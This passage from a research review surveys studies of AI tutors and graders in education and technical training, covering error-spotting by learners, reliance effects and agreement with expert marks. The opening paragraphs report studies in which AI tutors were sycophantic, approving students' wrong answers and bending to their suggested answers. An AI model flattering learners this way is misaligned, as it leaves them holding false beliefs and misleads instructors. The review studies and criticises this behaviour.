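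Even with this definition, the two LLMs that judged the replies often disagreed. GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies. The researchers reviewed all 530 disagreements and classed the reply as sycophantic in 520 of them. They also checked 98 usable cases in which the judges had agreed, and found 10 sycophantic replies that both had missed. If that proportion held across all such cases, the overall rate of sycophancy would be above 20 percent.

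Kasneci and Kasneci describe this as an initial study of two models, not an estimate of how common sycophancy is among AI tutors. The conversations were artificial, and the study did not measure whether learners kept the misconceptions. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes an experiment that also found large differences between models. Students' suggested answers shifted accuracy by 30 percent for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and by 8 percent for GPT-4o.

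### Giving the answer away

A tutor can also be accurate but leave the learner with nothing to do. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks whether x is 2. A tutor that replies that x is 5 and shows the full derivation is correct but gives the student no reason to think. A better reply would ask the student to put 2 into the equation and see what happens.

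SafeTutors tested ten open models and GPT-5-mini in mathematics, physics and chemistry, using student messages written to provoke bad tutoring. In single exchanges, Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer in 37.9 percent of its chemistry replies, and even the models that did this least did it 14 to 16 percent of the time. The models hardly ever challenged the student to think further.

The tutors rarely repaired misconceptions in longer conversations of five to eight turns. In the best results, the student's misconception became weaker in about a quarter of conversations. Failing to repair a misconception is less serious than reinforcing it, but it still leaves the learner with a false belief. The test may underestimate the tutors, because the researchers wrote each student's messages in advance, so a good explanation could not change what the student said next.

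The study's most striking increase was in harm to the relationship between learner and tutor, such as excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment. The rate of this harm, which doesn't include giving away answers or misconceptions, rose from 17.7 percent in single exchanges to 77.8 percent in longer ones. Meanwhile, the rate of false or misleading content fell from 60.5 to 11.9 percent. Course staff who checked only the facts in the tutor's replies could therefore conclude that longer conversations were safer. These percentages come from tests that deliberately provoked mostly older models, and would probably be lower in ordinary use.

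### Are the failures structural?

Yasir and colleagues suggest that the failures in logic come from the architecture of LLMs, not from a lack of information. The extra context hardly changed the scores, which supports the point about information. The claim about architecture has weaker support. All seven tutors were LLMs, but their errors ranged from rejecting almost everything unusual to accepting most of it, and the choice of model explained nearly all the variation. However, none of them kept both error rates low, as one would expect if they shared a limitation.

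Training can reduce these errors or make them worse. In *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) scored how clearly tutors told middle-school science students whether they were right, from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.95 for right answers and 0.48 when it needed to redirect a student. SocraticLM, a model trained for tutoring, scored 0.14 on redirection, while the general model it was built on scored 0.41. Liu and colleagues then trained models on paired examples of different student states, and the models' guidance improved substantially.

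*MUSE* (2026) examined programming problems with several valid solutions. Further training increased how often the LLM Gemma supported the student's own approach, from 51 to 61 percent when the student's initial idea was right and from 42 to 60 percent when it was wrong. Three models without this training also did better with correct ideas when they first asked how the student planned to solve the problem.

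Giving an AI tool more information can also help in some settings. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) tested a feedback tool on model solutions and found that it could largely avoid unfounded criticism if the prompt stated which assumptions were allowed. Using a larger model is less reliable. In single exchanges, the largest Qwen2.5 model in SafeTutors had a lower rate of harm than the smallest on 17 of 33 measures and a higher rate on 14.

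These results are evidence against a fixed limit, but they don't show that the next model will fix the problem. A new version may solve more exercises and still accept the same bad reasoning.

### Letting a subject model make the diagnosis

When an explicit subject model judges the work and the LLM only discusses it, the judgement does not depend on how convincing the learner's explanation sounds. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (2012) describes a program that checks whether a proof step is sound, relevant and of a suitable size. By default, it reports on soundness immediately and mentions size or relevance only if the step fails the tutor's requirements for them. A roundabout step can therefore count as valid and still prompt advice about a shorter route.

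Luo and colleagues' circuit tutor divides the work the same way in technical training. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) also separates checking from replying, but some of its checkers are LLMs. Their mistakes can pass into the reply, much as the judge repeated the peer's errors in the logic test.

Yasir and colleagues recommend a hybrid but did not build or test one, so we can't tell from their study how much it would help. The LLM in a hybrid would still need supervision. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025), an LLM wrote hints for 1,050 situations from a logic tutoring system, and 75 percent were accurate. Raters found them clear but less good at explaining why the student needed that hint. If the subject model supplied the next step, the LLM would have fewer chances to get that step wrong.

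An AI tutor's model of the subject can also contain errors. *From SQL Errors to Concept Gaps* (2026) describes a map of concepts and their connections for courses in SQL, a database language. Experts rated 63.8 percent of the connections fully correct and 7.4 percent invalid. They rated 60.9 percent of the concepts both valid and meaningful, while GPT-4o-mini rated 90.7 percent fully valid. An instructor should not rely on an LLM alone to approve such a map.

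A hybrid could also resist pressure better, as long as the LLM cannot overrule the subject model. The trainee whose notes say 1 ampere might get a gentler explanation, but the verdict would stay the same. Finding the cause of the error is harder. More than one misconception leads to that answer, so the tutor still has to ask how the trainee reached it.

Explicit models work best where people can write down the permitted steps, as in logic or a circuit calculation. Fault-finding on a real machine is less orderly because an experienced technician may start with a smell, a recent repair or the part that usually fails. A solver can check whether a meter reading fits the suspected fault, but not whether that fault was a sensible place to start.

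## Can learners catch the tool's mistakes, and does relying on it weaken that ability?

Learners catch most wrong solutions when asked to judge finished work in a subject they have studied, but far fewer while using an AI tutor to learn something new. People who let a tool supply the answers tend to do worse once they lose access to it, but researchers have barely tested whether they become worse at spotting its mistakes.

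Checking an answer takes much of the knowledge that the learner came to the tutor to get. A trainee who mistakes a parallel circuit for a series one sees nothing wrong when the tutor approves the answer, because it matches what they already believe. If the tutor rejects a right answer, the trainee at least has a reason to look at the circuit again. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on LLM feedback in statistics education, cites earlier research in which feedback that called a wrong answer correct was particularly harmful because students found the error harder to detect.

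### Judging a finished solution

Deutsch and Oca, who tested GPT-5.1 on basic physics questions, also surveyed 38 engineering students at one university. All had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions with GPT-5.1's answer and a short rationale, decided whether each solution was correct, and rated their confidence. Two of the solutions were wrong, with errors that GPT-5.1 had made in most of its trials.

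| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Accepted it | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9 percent) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1 percent), so they were more often too suspicious than too trusting. The survey also asked how good they were at detecting hallucinations, which may have made them more suspicious. In places the paper's text describes students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, which is the reverse of what the counts show.

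The students' confidence ratings poorly predicted whether they were right. Most ratings were high whether the judgement was correct or not, and several students who accepted a wrong solution were highly confident about it.

Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements. The correlation was −0.364 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Deutsch and Oca interpret this as poorer detection of hallucinations, but the score covered all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. The heavier users may have been too suspicious. With only 38 students, the true relationship could be anything from strong to almost nothing. The direction of cause is also unclear, since students who find mechanics hard may turn to AI more often.

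### Catching errors while learning

A trainee has to notice a tool's mistakes while working on an exercise, not while judging a list of replies. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) came closer to this situation. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed factual errors into some of its answers, and recruited 177 college students and adult learners. The learners worked through practice problems and could consult an online textbook or a search engine at any time. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

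Learners had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the lead researcher's university. Some may have noticed an error but not bothered to report it. But learners whose chatbot made errors got only 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent in a group whose chatbot made none, so many of them evidently believed what they read.

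The students in Deutsch and Oca's survey rejected 92 percent of the wrong solutions. They already knew something about the subject, and their only task was to judge the solutions. The two studies also used different errors in different subjects, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from attention. The lower figure is safer to plan around when a course covers a new topic.

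Li and colleagues also asked learners how they had evaluated the replies. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, a method that fails when their knowledge is missing or wrong. Others assumed that the chatbot was more reliable than they were, partly because its replies sounded fluent and confident. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

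The effects varied between groups. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English reported fewer errors. The language difference matters in trades where many trainees study in a second language. Women and learners with less knowledge of statistics had a larger drop in accuracy. The result for chatbot experience runs opposite to Deutsch and Oca's correlation, which is another reason not to conclude that using AI in itself makes people worse at spotting errors.

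### How learners decide that an answer is right

Engineering students often trust an AI tool's answer without checking it, especially early in their studies. *Student Use of Generative AI in Structural Engineering* (Swenty, Dymond and colleagues, 2026) studied 194 students in four types of course at two universities. The students solved homework problems by hand and, about a week later, solved them again using only an AI tool of their choice. They then explained how they had decided that the tool's answer was correct.

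| Basis for accepting the answer | Second-year courses | Fourth-year course |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or faith | 40% | 27% |
| Handwritten check | Under 33% | 46% |
| Logic or judgement | Under 25% | 27% |

The fourth-year course had only 22 participants. They were designing a concrete beam while the second-years worked on statics and mechanics, so the difference may come partly from the problems. The exercise also counted only as extra credit, so a student had little to lose by trusting the tool. Students may check more carefully when a wrong answer loses them marks, or claim to have checked more than they did.

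How reliable a handwritten check is depends on the skill of the person doing it. One of the second-year problems asked for a moment of inertia, a measure of how strongly the shape of a beam's cross-section resists bending. Only 20 to 29 percent of students got it right by hand, while more than half got it right with AI. Swenty and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem a second time. When the two answers to such a problem disagree, the AI's is more likely to be right, and a student who always preferred their own would lose marks by checking. The disagreement is still a useful reason to ask an instructor.

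More advanced students don't necessarily use better methods to check answers. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Just over half of the 96 usable comments described an impression, such as an answer that seemed illogical, too long or too general. Students can catch nonsense this way, but not a plausible wrong answer such as the support forces Hope and colleagues got for the overhanging beam.

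The other comments described some form of verification. Seventy percent of these mentioned an outside check, such as consulting lecture slides or a textbook, or running the code. The remaining 30 percent described going back to the same model to repeat the question, request a source or ask how confident it was. Repeating the question won't expose an error that the model makes every time.

Running the code is the best of these checks because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds. One student described code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but failed when tested. An electrical trainee can often test an answer with a meter, if the circuit is safe to energise. A trainee choosing a cable can't rely on a test like this, because an undersized cable will usually work at first.

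### Learning from wrong feedback

Wrong feedback does not always prevent learning. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that assigned 252 learners on an online mathematics platform to four groups. Three groups received LLM feedback on twelve problems, with errors in none, half or all of the feedback, and the fourth received no feedback. Everyone answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured the change in score.

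Learners improved significantly whether all the feedback was right or all of it was wrong, and both groups gained more than the group without feedback. Learners who received only wrong feedback spent more time on the work and were more confused than those who received none. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback, and thought about it more deeply as a result. This is plausible because earlier research found that correcting a faulty worked solution can teach more than studying a correct one. But Steinbach's team inferred the deeper thinking from the pattern of results. Their trial covered only a few school-type problems and did not look at long-term effects.

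The group with errors in half of its feedback, which is closer to real use because real tutors mix right and wrong answers, did not improve significantly. One possible explanation is that learners soon stop trusting a tutor that is always wrong, but have to judge each answer from one that is sometimes right. A tutor that is right 95 times out of 100 gives even less warning of its errors. The result for entirely wrong feedback is therefore no reason for a course to tolerate errors, particularly when a trainee may act on an answer before working out what is wrong with it.

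Prior knowledge affected only one outcome. Learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback, which fits the larger losses that Li and colleagues found among learners who knew less.

### Warnings and shorter answers

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised algebra with hints from a cartoon fox. One group saw a popup saying that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The other group's popup only asked them to read the fox's messages carefully.

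Pupils who saw the warning requested an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time taken. Asking for more hints is a poor way to check a fox described as unreliable, but the pupils may have wanted clarification or felt less sure of themselves. The fox's hints were always correct, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps anyone catch an error.

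The chatbot's style may matter more. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that learners detected more logical errors when the chatbot gave shorter answers, although they did not consult other resources more often. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, but the effects on learning were mixed. Expressing uncertainty in every reply does not help learners tell wrong replies from right ones, and it may also discourage them from following good advice.

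### When the tool is taken away

A learner's results with a tool can improve while their own skill declines. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. The school was in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of direct answers. A control group used traditional resources such as the textbook.

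During practice, grades were 48 percent higher with GPT Base than in the control group and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers withdrew the tools, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but its students did not make a comparable gain when working alone. An instructor who sees only AI-assisted work can therefore badly overestimate what a class can do without the tool.

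The experiment doesn't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor combined hints with material from teachers. Some of the harm from GPT Base may also have come from wrong answers. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied flawed answers onto their practice sheets. It also reports that how much students thought they had learned didn't match how they performed. If trainees misjudge their progress in the same way, a course questionnaire won't reveal the problem.

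Reliance can reduce later performance even when the tool makes no mistakes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some adults an assistant based on GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems. The researchers had supplied it with each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. After 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning and gave participants three more. People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while a control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

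That experiment probably overstated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weaker participants in the AI group could pass this threshold with the assistant's help. A second experiment, which analyzed data from 585 people, instead excluded participants based on an unaided pretest. The gap narrowed to 71 versus 77 percent, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

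How people used the assistant made a larger difference. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The few who had not used the assistant solved 89 percent. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may partly reflect motivation.

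The loss may have more to do with effort than with forgetting or failing to learn, since sessions lasted about 15 minutes and most adults have seen fractions before. Participants had less reason to keep trying than an apprentice facing a practical exam, because they earned the same however many problems they solved.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for technical training. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

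The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Without AI, everyone then took a quiz on concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding and diagnosing faults). The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17 percent, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percent.

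The AI group did not finish significantly faster, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 participants, the AI group was significantly faster but again did worse on the quiz.

Screen recordings revealed six ways of using the assistant.

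| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
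| Repeatedly asked AI to find faults or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People could use AI to write code and still score well. The two highest scorers worked much like those who delegated everything to AI, but then asked questions about the code they received. The people who relied on AI to find faults were the slowest and scored lowest. They were busy throughout, so an instructor watching them might have thought they were learning a lot.

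The groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been stronger or more curious learners. The habits in the table are worth testing, but the table can't show that teaching a weaker trainee to ask conceptual questions would raise their score to 65 percent.

The largest gap between the AI and control groups was in the debugging questions. People without AI had encountered more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, which is probably how they learned to diagnose errors. The researchers had not specified this analysis in advance. If this explanation is right, a tool that removes every obstacle also deprives trainees of practice in fault-finding, which is much of what a maintenance course is meant to teach.

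### Results in the other direction

AI help can also improve learning, particularly when the alternative is no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a mathematics experiment with 274 participants. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those without help. Help written by human tutors was not significantly better or worse than ChatGPT's. These results are compatible with the Turkish experiment, because students with GPT Base could have a chatbot do the work for them.

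*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) studied trainee tutors who received explanations from an LLM during online training. As the title indicates, the benefit depended on learners choosing to use the feedback. People who seek out an explanation may be more motivated than those who don't, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of motivation.

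*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical review of many studies, found no significant difference in effect between disciplines, types of learning task or versions of ChatGPT. This gives some support for applying results from mathematics to engineering courses. However, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the effects are equal, and university coursework is very different from an apprenticeship.

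### Does reliance weaken judgement itself?

A person can get better results with a tool, do worse without it, and be good or bad at judging its output. The main studies differ in which of these they measured.

| Study | Performance with the tool | Performance without it | Ability to judge its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca | Not measured | Not measured | Verdicts on four solutions |
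| Li and colleagues (2025) | Practice problems | Not a main measure | Reports of planted errors |
| Steinbach and colleagues | Time on task | Gain between tests | Ratings of accuracy |
| Swenty and colleagues | Homework answers | The same homework, a week earlier | Students' accounts of their checks |
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice grades | Grades after losing access | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Practice problems | Three final problems | Not measured |
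| Shen and Tamkin | Time and completion | Quiz | Debugging questions, as a substitute |

None of these researchers had people learn with or without AI and then tested how well each group caught errors in a tool's output. Shen and Tamkin came closest because they tested debugging, and someone who can't debug code will struggle to find faults in code written by an AI tool. But their quiz did not include reviewing an AI answer, and a programmer at work could run the code or look things up.

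The case that reliance weakens judgement therefore rests on two findings from different groups of people. Learners who let a tool do the work end up knowing less, and learners who know less are worse at recognising its errors. Together they make the effect likely, at least in subjects people are still learning. It need not apply to an experienced engineer who hands over a routine calculation and would notice an absurd result.

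Practice with a tool could also strengthen this ability by teaching people where the tool tends to fail. That would fit the finding by Li and colleagues that people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. A trainee whose AI tutor has misread three wiring photographs will probably check its reading of the fourth more carefully, but only if someone or something revealed the first three mistakes.

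The experiments on reliance were also short compared with an apprenticeship. Liu and colleagues measured effects after minutes, and Shen and Tamkin after about half an hour. In Turkey, the AI tutors covered about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani and colleagues. An apprentice may use the same tool for three years. Over that time the losses could build up, or work on real equipment could make up for the lost practice.

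## How closely do AI marks match expert marks?

AI marks come closest to expert marks when the task can be split into small, definite decisions, such as whether a line of working uses the right equation. In one test on engineering mathematics, the best model agreed with instructors on 89 to 99 percent of such decisions. On long psychology essays, three models combined chose the same degree class as the examiners in only 35 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the university. Results for technical exams and programming work vary widely and depend on how researchers measure agreement. Some measures can hide cases where the AI wrongly passes or fails a student.

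### Measuring agreement

Suppose an instructor and an AI grader mark the same eight maintenance tests out of 10, with a pass mark of 5.

| Trainee | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| AI grader | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Exact agreement is the share of scripts that the AI grader and the expert give the same mark. Here it is two out of eight, or 25 percent. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between their marks, regardless of which is higher. The gaps add up to 10 marks, so the MAE is 1.25. Rank correlation measures how similarly they rank the scripts, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. It is 0.95 here because the AI grader gives some scripts equal marks but never ranks a weaker script above a stronger one.

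Each measure misses something. Exact agreement treats a gap of one mark the same as a gap of five. Rank correlation would still be 0.95 if the AI grader took three marks off everyone. MAE can look good when most marks are close together, so a grader that ignored the tests and gave everyone 6 would be only 2 marks out on average.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce, and penalises large gaps most:

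QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of scripts that received mark i from the instructor and mark j from the AI grader. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the AI grader's marks were shuffled at random among the scripts. The factor (k − 1)², where k is the number of possible marks, cancels out, so each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the two marks. A gap of four marks counts as much as sixteen gaps of one mark.

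For the eight tests, the squared gaps are 4, 4, 1, 0, 0, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 18. To find the chance figure, we pair every instructor mark with every AI mark. The squared gaps for these 64 pairs add up to 384, an average of 48 for every eight pairs. QWK is therefore 1 − 18/48, or 0.625. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The grader that gives everyone 6 also scores 0.

Both sets of marks average 5.5, so a course that compared only averages would find nothing wrong. But the instructor failed A, B and C, while the AI grader passed B and C, so two of the three trainees who should have failed would get a certificate. None of the four measures reveals this, because none uses the pass mark. To detect such errors, a course has to count wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

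### Psychology essays at three universities

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026) reports a Cambridge-led study of 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three UK universities had submitted for formal assessment. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay out of 100 without seeing any marked examples. The researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608. They also averaged the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

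The table shows the results for the combined marks. A degree class is a band of marks, such as 60 to 69 for an upper second.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Same degree class | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| MAE | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Cambridge and Nottingham had the same mean absolute error (MAE) but very different quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). The examiners' marks were closer together at Nottingham, so an error of 5 points was larger relative to the differences between essays.

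At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the AI marks were only slightly more accurate than giving every essay the university's average mark. The AI's root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 7.3 at Cambridge, 6.7 at Nottingham and 10.5 at Manchester Metropolitan. Using the average mark would have produced errors of 9.0, 7.0 and 11.2. However, the AI marks put the essays in a partly correct order, which giving them all the same mark cannot do.

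No model or prompt was best everywhere. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. The mix of strong and weak essays explained only about 0.4 points of the 3.1-point difference in MAE between those two universities. The rest arose because the AI marks were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan even for essays in the same degree class. A good result at one institution therefore does not remove the need for a local test. In technical training, these findings apply best to project reports and written justifications of a design, and provide little evidence about marking calculations.

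### Compression towards the middle

All three models gave weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few.

| Examiners' mark | Average difference in the AI mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When examiners' marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the AI marks differed by only about 3 points on average. Some narrowing also occurs between human markers. If two examiners' marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, an essay that one marks 10 points above average will get about 6 points above average from the other. The difference narrowed much more with the AI marks, whose spread was 46 to 83 percent of the examiners'. The researchers had chosen the prompts with the lowest root mean squared error, which may have favoured marks near the middle.

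A separate study of 50 bioscience essays found the same pattern in two versions of ChatGPT. According to Times Higher Education, the overall marks were fairly close to human marks on average but differed considerably on individual criteria. In one case, the AI and human marks differed by 40 points out of 100. ChatGPT's average marks were usually higher than the human ones, while the models in the OPRAISE study marked slightly too low on average, so instructors can't assume that an AI grader will be generous or strict.

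Compression is hard to correct. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks in the middle improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its MAE from 7.4 to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the examiners' spread raised QWK further but increased the MAE to 7.6, because it also magnified individual errors. Stretching also cannot separate identical marks. In the maintenance tests, the AI grader gave B, C and D 5 each, although only D deserves to pass.

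Compression does the most harm near the pass mark, where a course most needs accurate marks. In the OPRAISE study, the pass mark was 40, so an essay worth 35 could easily pass. Compression may affect marks for calculations less, because those marks are usually the sum of separate decisions about each step.

### Sensitivity to language

The AI marks depended more on how students wrote than the examiners' marks did. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay, including length, vocabulary and sentence structure. These features and the choice of university accounted for 38.5 percent of the variation in the combined AI marks, compared with 11.1 percent for the examiners' marks. The combined marks are averages across three models, which makes such patterns clearer, but the figure for each model alone was still at least 32 percent.

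Examiners and models both gave higher marks to longer essays with richer vocabulary. Only the AI marks rose with sentence complexity, but this correlation doesn't prove that complex sentences caused the higher marks. The pattern varied between universities, and at Nottingham the AI marks were no more closely correlated with most of the features than the examiners' marks were.

A good fault report may be only a few lines giving the fault, the repair and the meter reading afterwards. An AI grader that favours elaborate sentences could mark it below a fluent report that never identifies the fault. This would particularly disadvantage trainees working in a second language. An instructor can check for this bias by giving the grader plain and elaborate versions of the same technical content. The marks should be the same unless the course assesses writing style.

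### Models that agree and are wrong together

Asking a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the OPRAISE study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63.4 percent of essays, although they came from different companies. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 18.8 percent of essays.

Averaging marks from several models reduces error when the models' errors cancel out. If three models made independent errors of similar size, with no shared bias, averaging would reduce the typical error by about 42 percent. At Manchester Metropolitan, a simple average had a root mean squared error of 10.5, only slightly lower than the 10.6 to 10.9 for the individual models. However, averaging meant the researchers didn't have to guess which model would do best at each university.

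The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. All three chose the same degree class for 56 percent of essays, and at least two did for over 99 percent, so a majority vote would almost always produce a degree class, whether right or wrong. Running the same model again was no better as a way to catch errors. When OPRAISE had the models mark a sample of essays repeatedly, 84 to 99 percent of the marks were identical, depending on the model.

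### Marks for technical work

Some of the closest agreement between AI and expert marks has been on photographs of handwritten mathematics. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs on 600 submissions from courses in numerical methods and dynamics. Each question had a mark scheme of five to nine items, and the LLM had to decide which applied. Gemini 3 Flash matched the instructors on 96 to 99 percent of items in numerical methods and 89 to 93 percent in dynamics.

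Those figures describe single items, and a script contains several. On a five-item dynamics question, Gemini marked 89 percent of items correctly. If its errors fell at random, about 56 percent of scripts would have all five items marked correctly. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in bad photographs. Misread images accounted for 87 percent of Gemini's errors. Gemini also gave undeserved credit 2.5 times as often as it withheld earned credit. With some blurred or rotated images, it reported a correct answer that the student had not written.

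Circuit sketches are closer to everyday work in the electrical trades. Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested a system on a quiz about voltage dividers and batteries in parallel, taken by about 15 students in an industrial electronics course. With GPT-5.2, the system's marks differed from the lecturer's by an average of 7.8 points out of 100. Overmarking and undermarking almost cancelled out, so the class average was only 0.2 points off, but a typical student's mark was off by enough to turn a narrow fail into a pass. The test covered one quiz and one lecturer, so the result doesn't show how well the system would mark a full exam.

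Errors were larger in a discrete mathematics exam, which included proofs and algorithms. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models mark 28 scripts with a strict prompt and a lenient one. The lowest mean absolute error for the total mark was 8.0, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the lenient prompt, which is large because the human totals covered a range of only about 30 marks. Even in the best cases, models gave a question the same mark as the human only 22 percent of the time on average.

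The lenient prompt brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks closer to the human totals on average, reducing the mean absolute error from 12.7 to 8.0. But the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so the marks were a poorer guide to which students had done better. Both correlations are uncertain because there were only 28 scripts. Courses that rank trainees could still reasonably prefer a different prompt from courses that apply a fixed pass mark.

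In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) compared their system's marks with earlier staff marks for 171 programming notebooks, which combine code, its output, charts and written analysis. The notebooks came from nine machine learning lab assessments. With GPT-4.1, the mean absolute error (MAE) ranged from about 4 to 20 percent of the maximum mark. In the worst case it was 26 marks out of 130, even though the correlation with the staff marks was 0.93. The system had ranked the students in nearly the right order but given many of them the wrong mark.

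Hajizada and colleagues found less stable marks across repeat runs than the OPRAISE study did. They marked the same 23 homework notebooks five times with each of four models. GPT-4.1 gave 65 percent of students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for only 13 percent, and its totals for one student varied by up to 5 points. GPT-5, the newer model, was less consistent because it could not be run at the low temperature setting that made GPT-4.1 steadier.

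### What makes a task easier to mark

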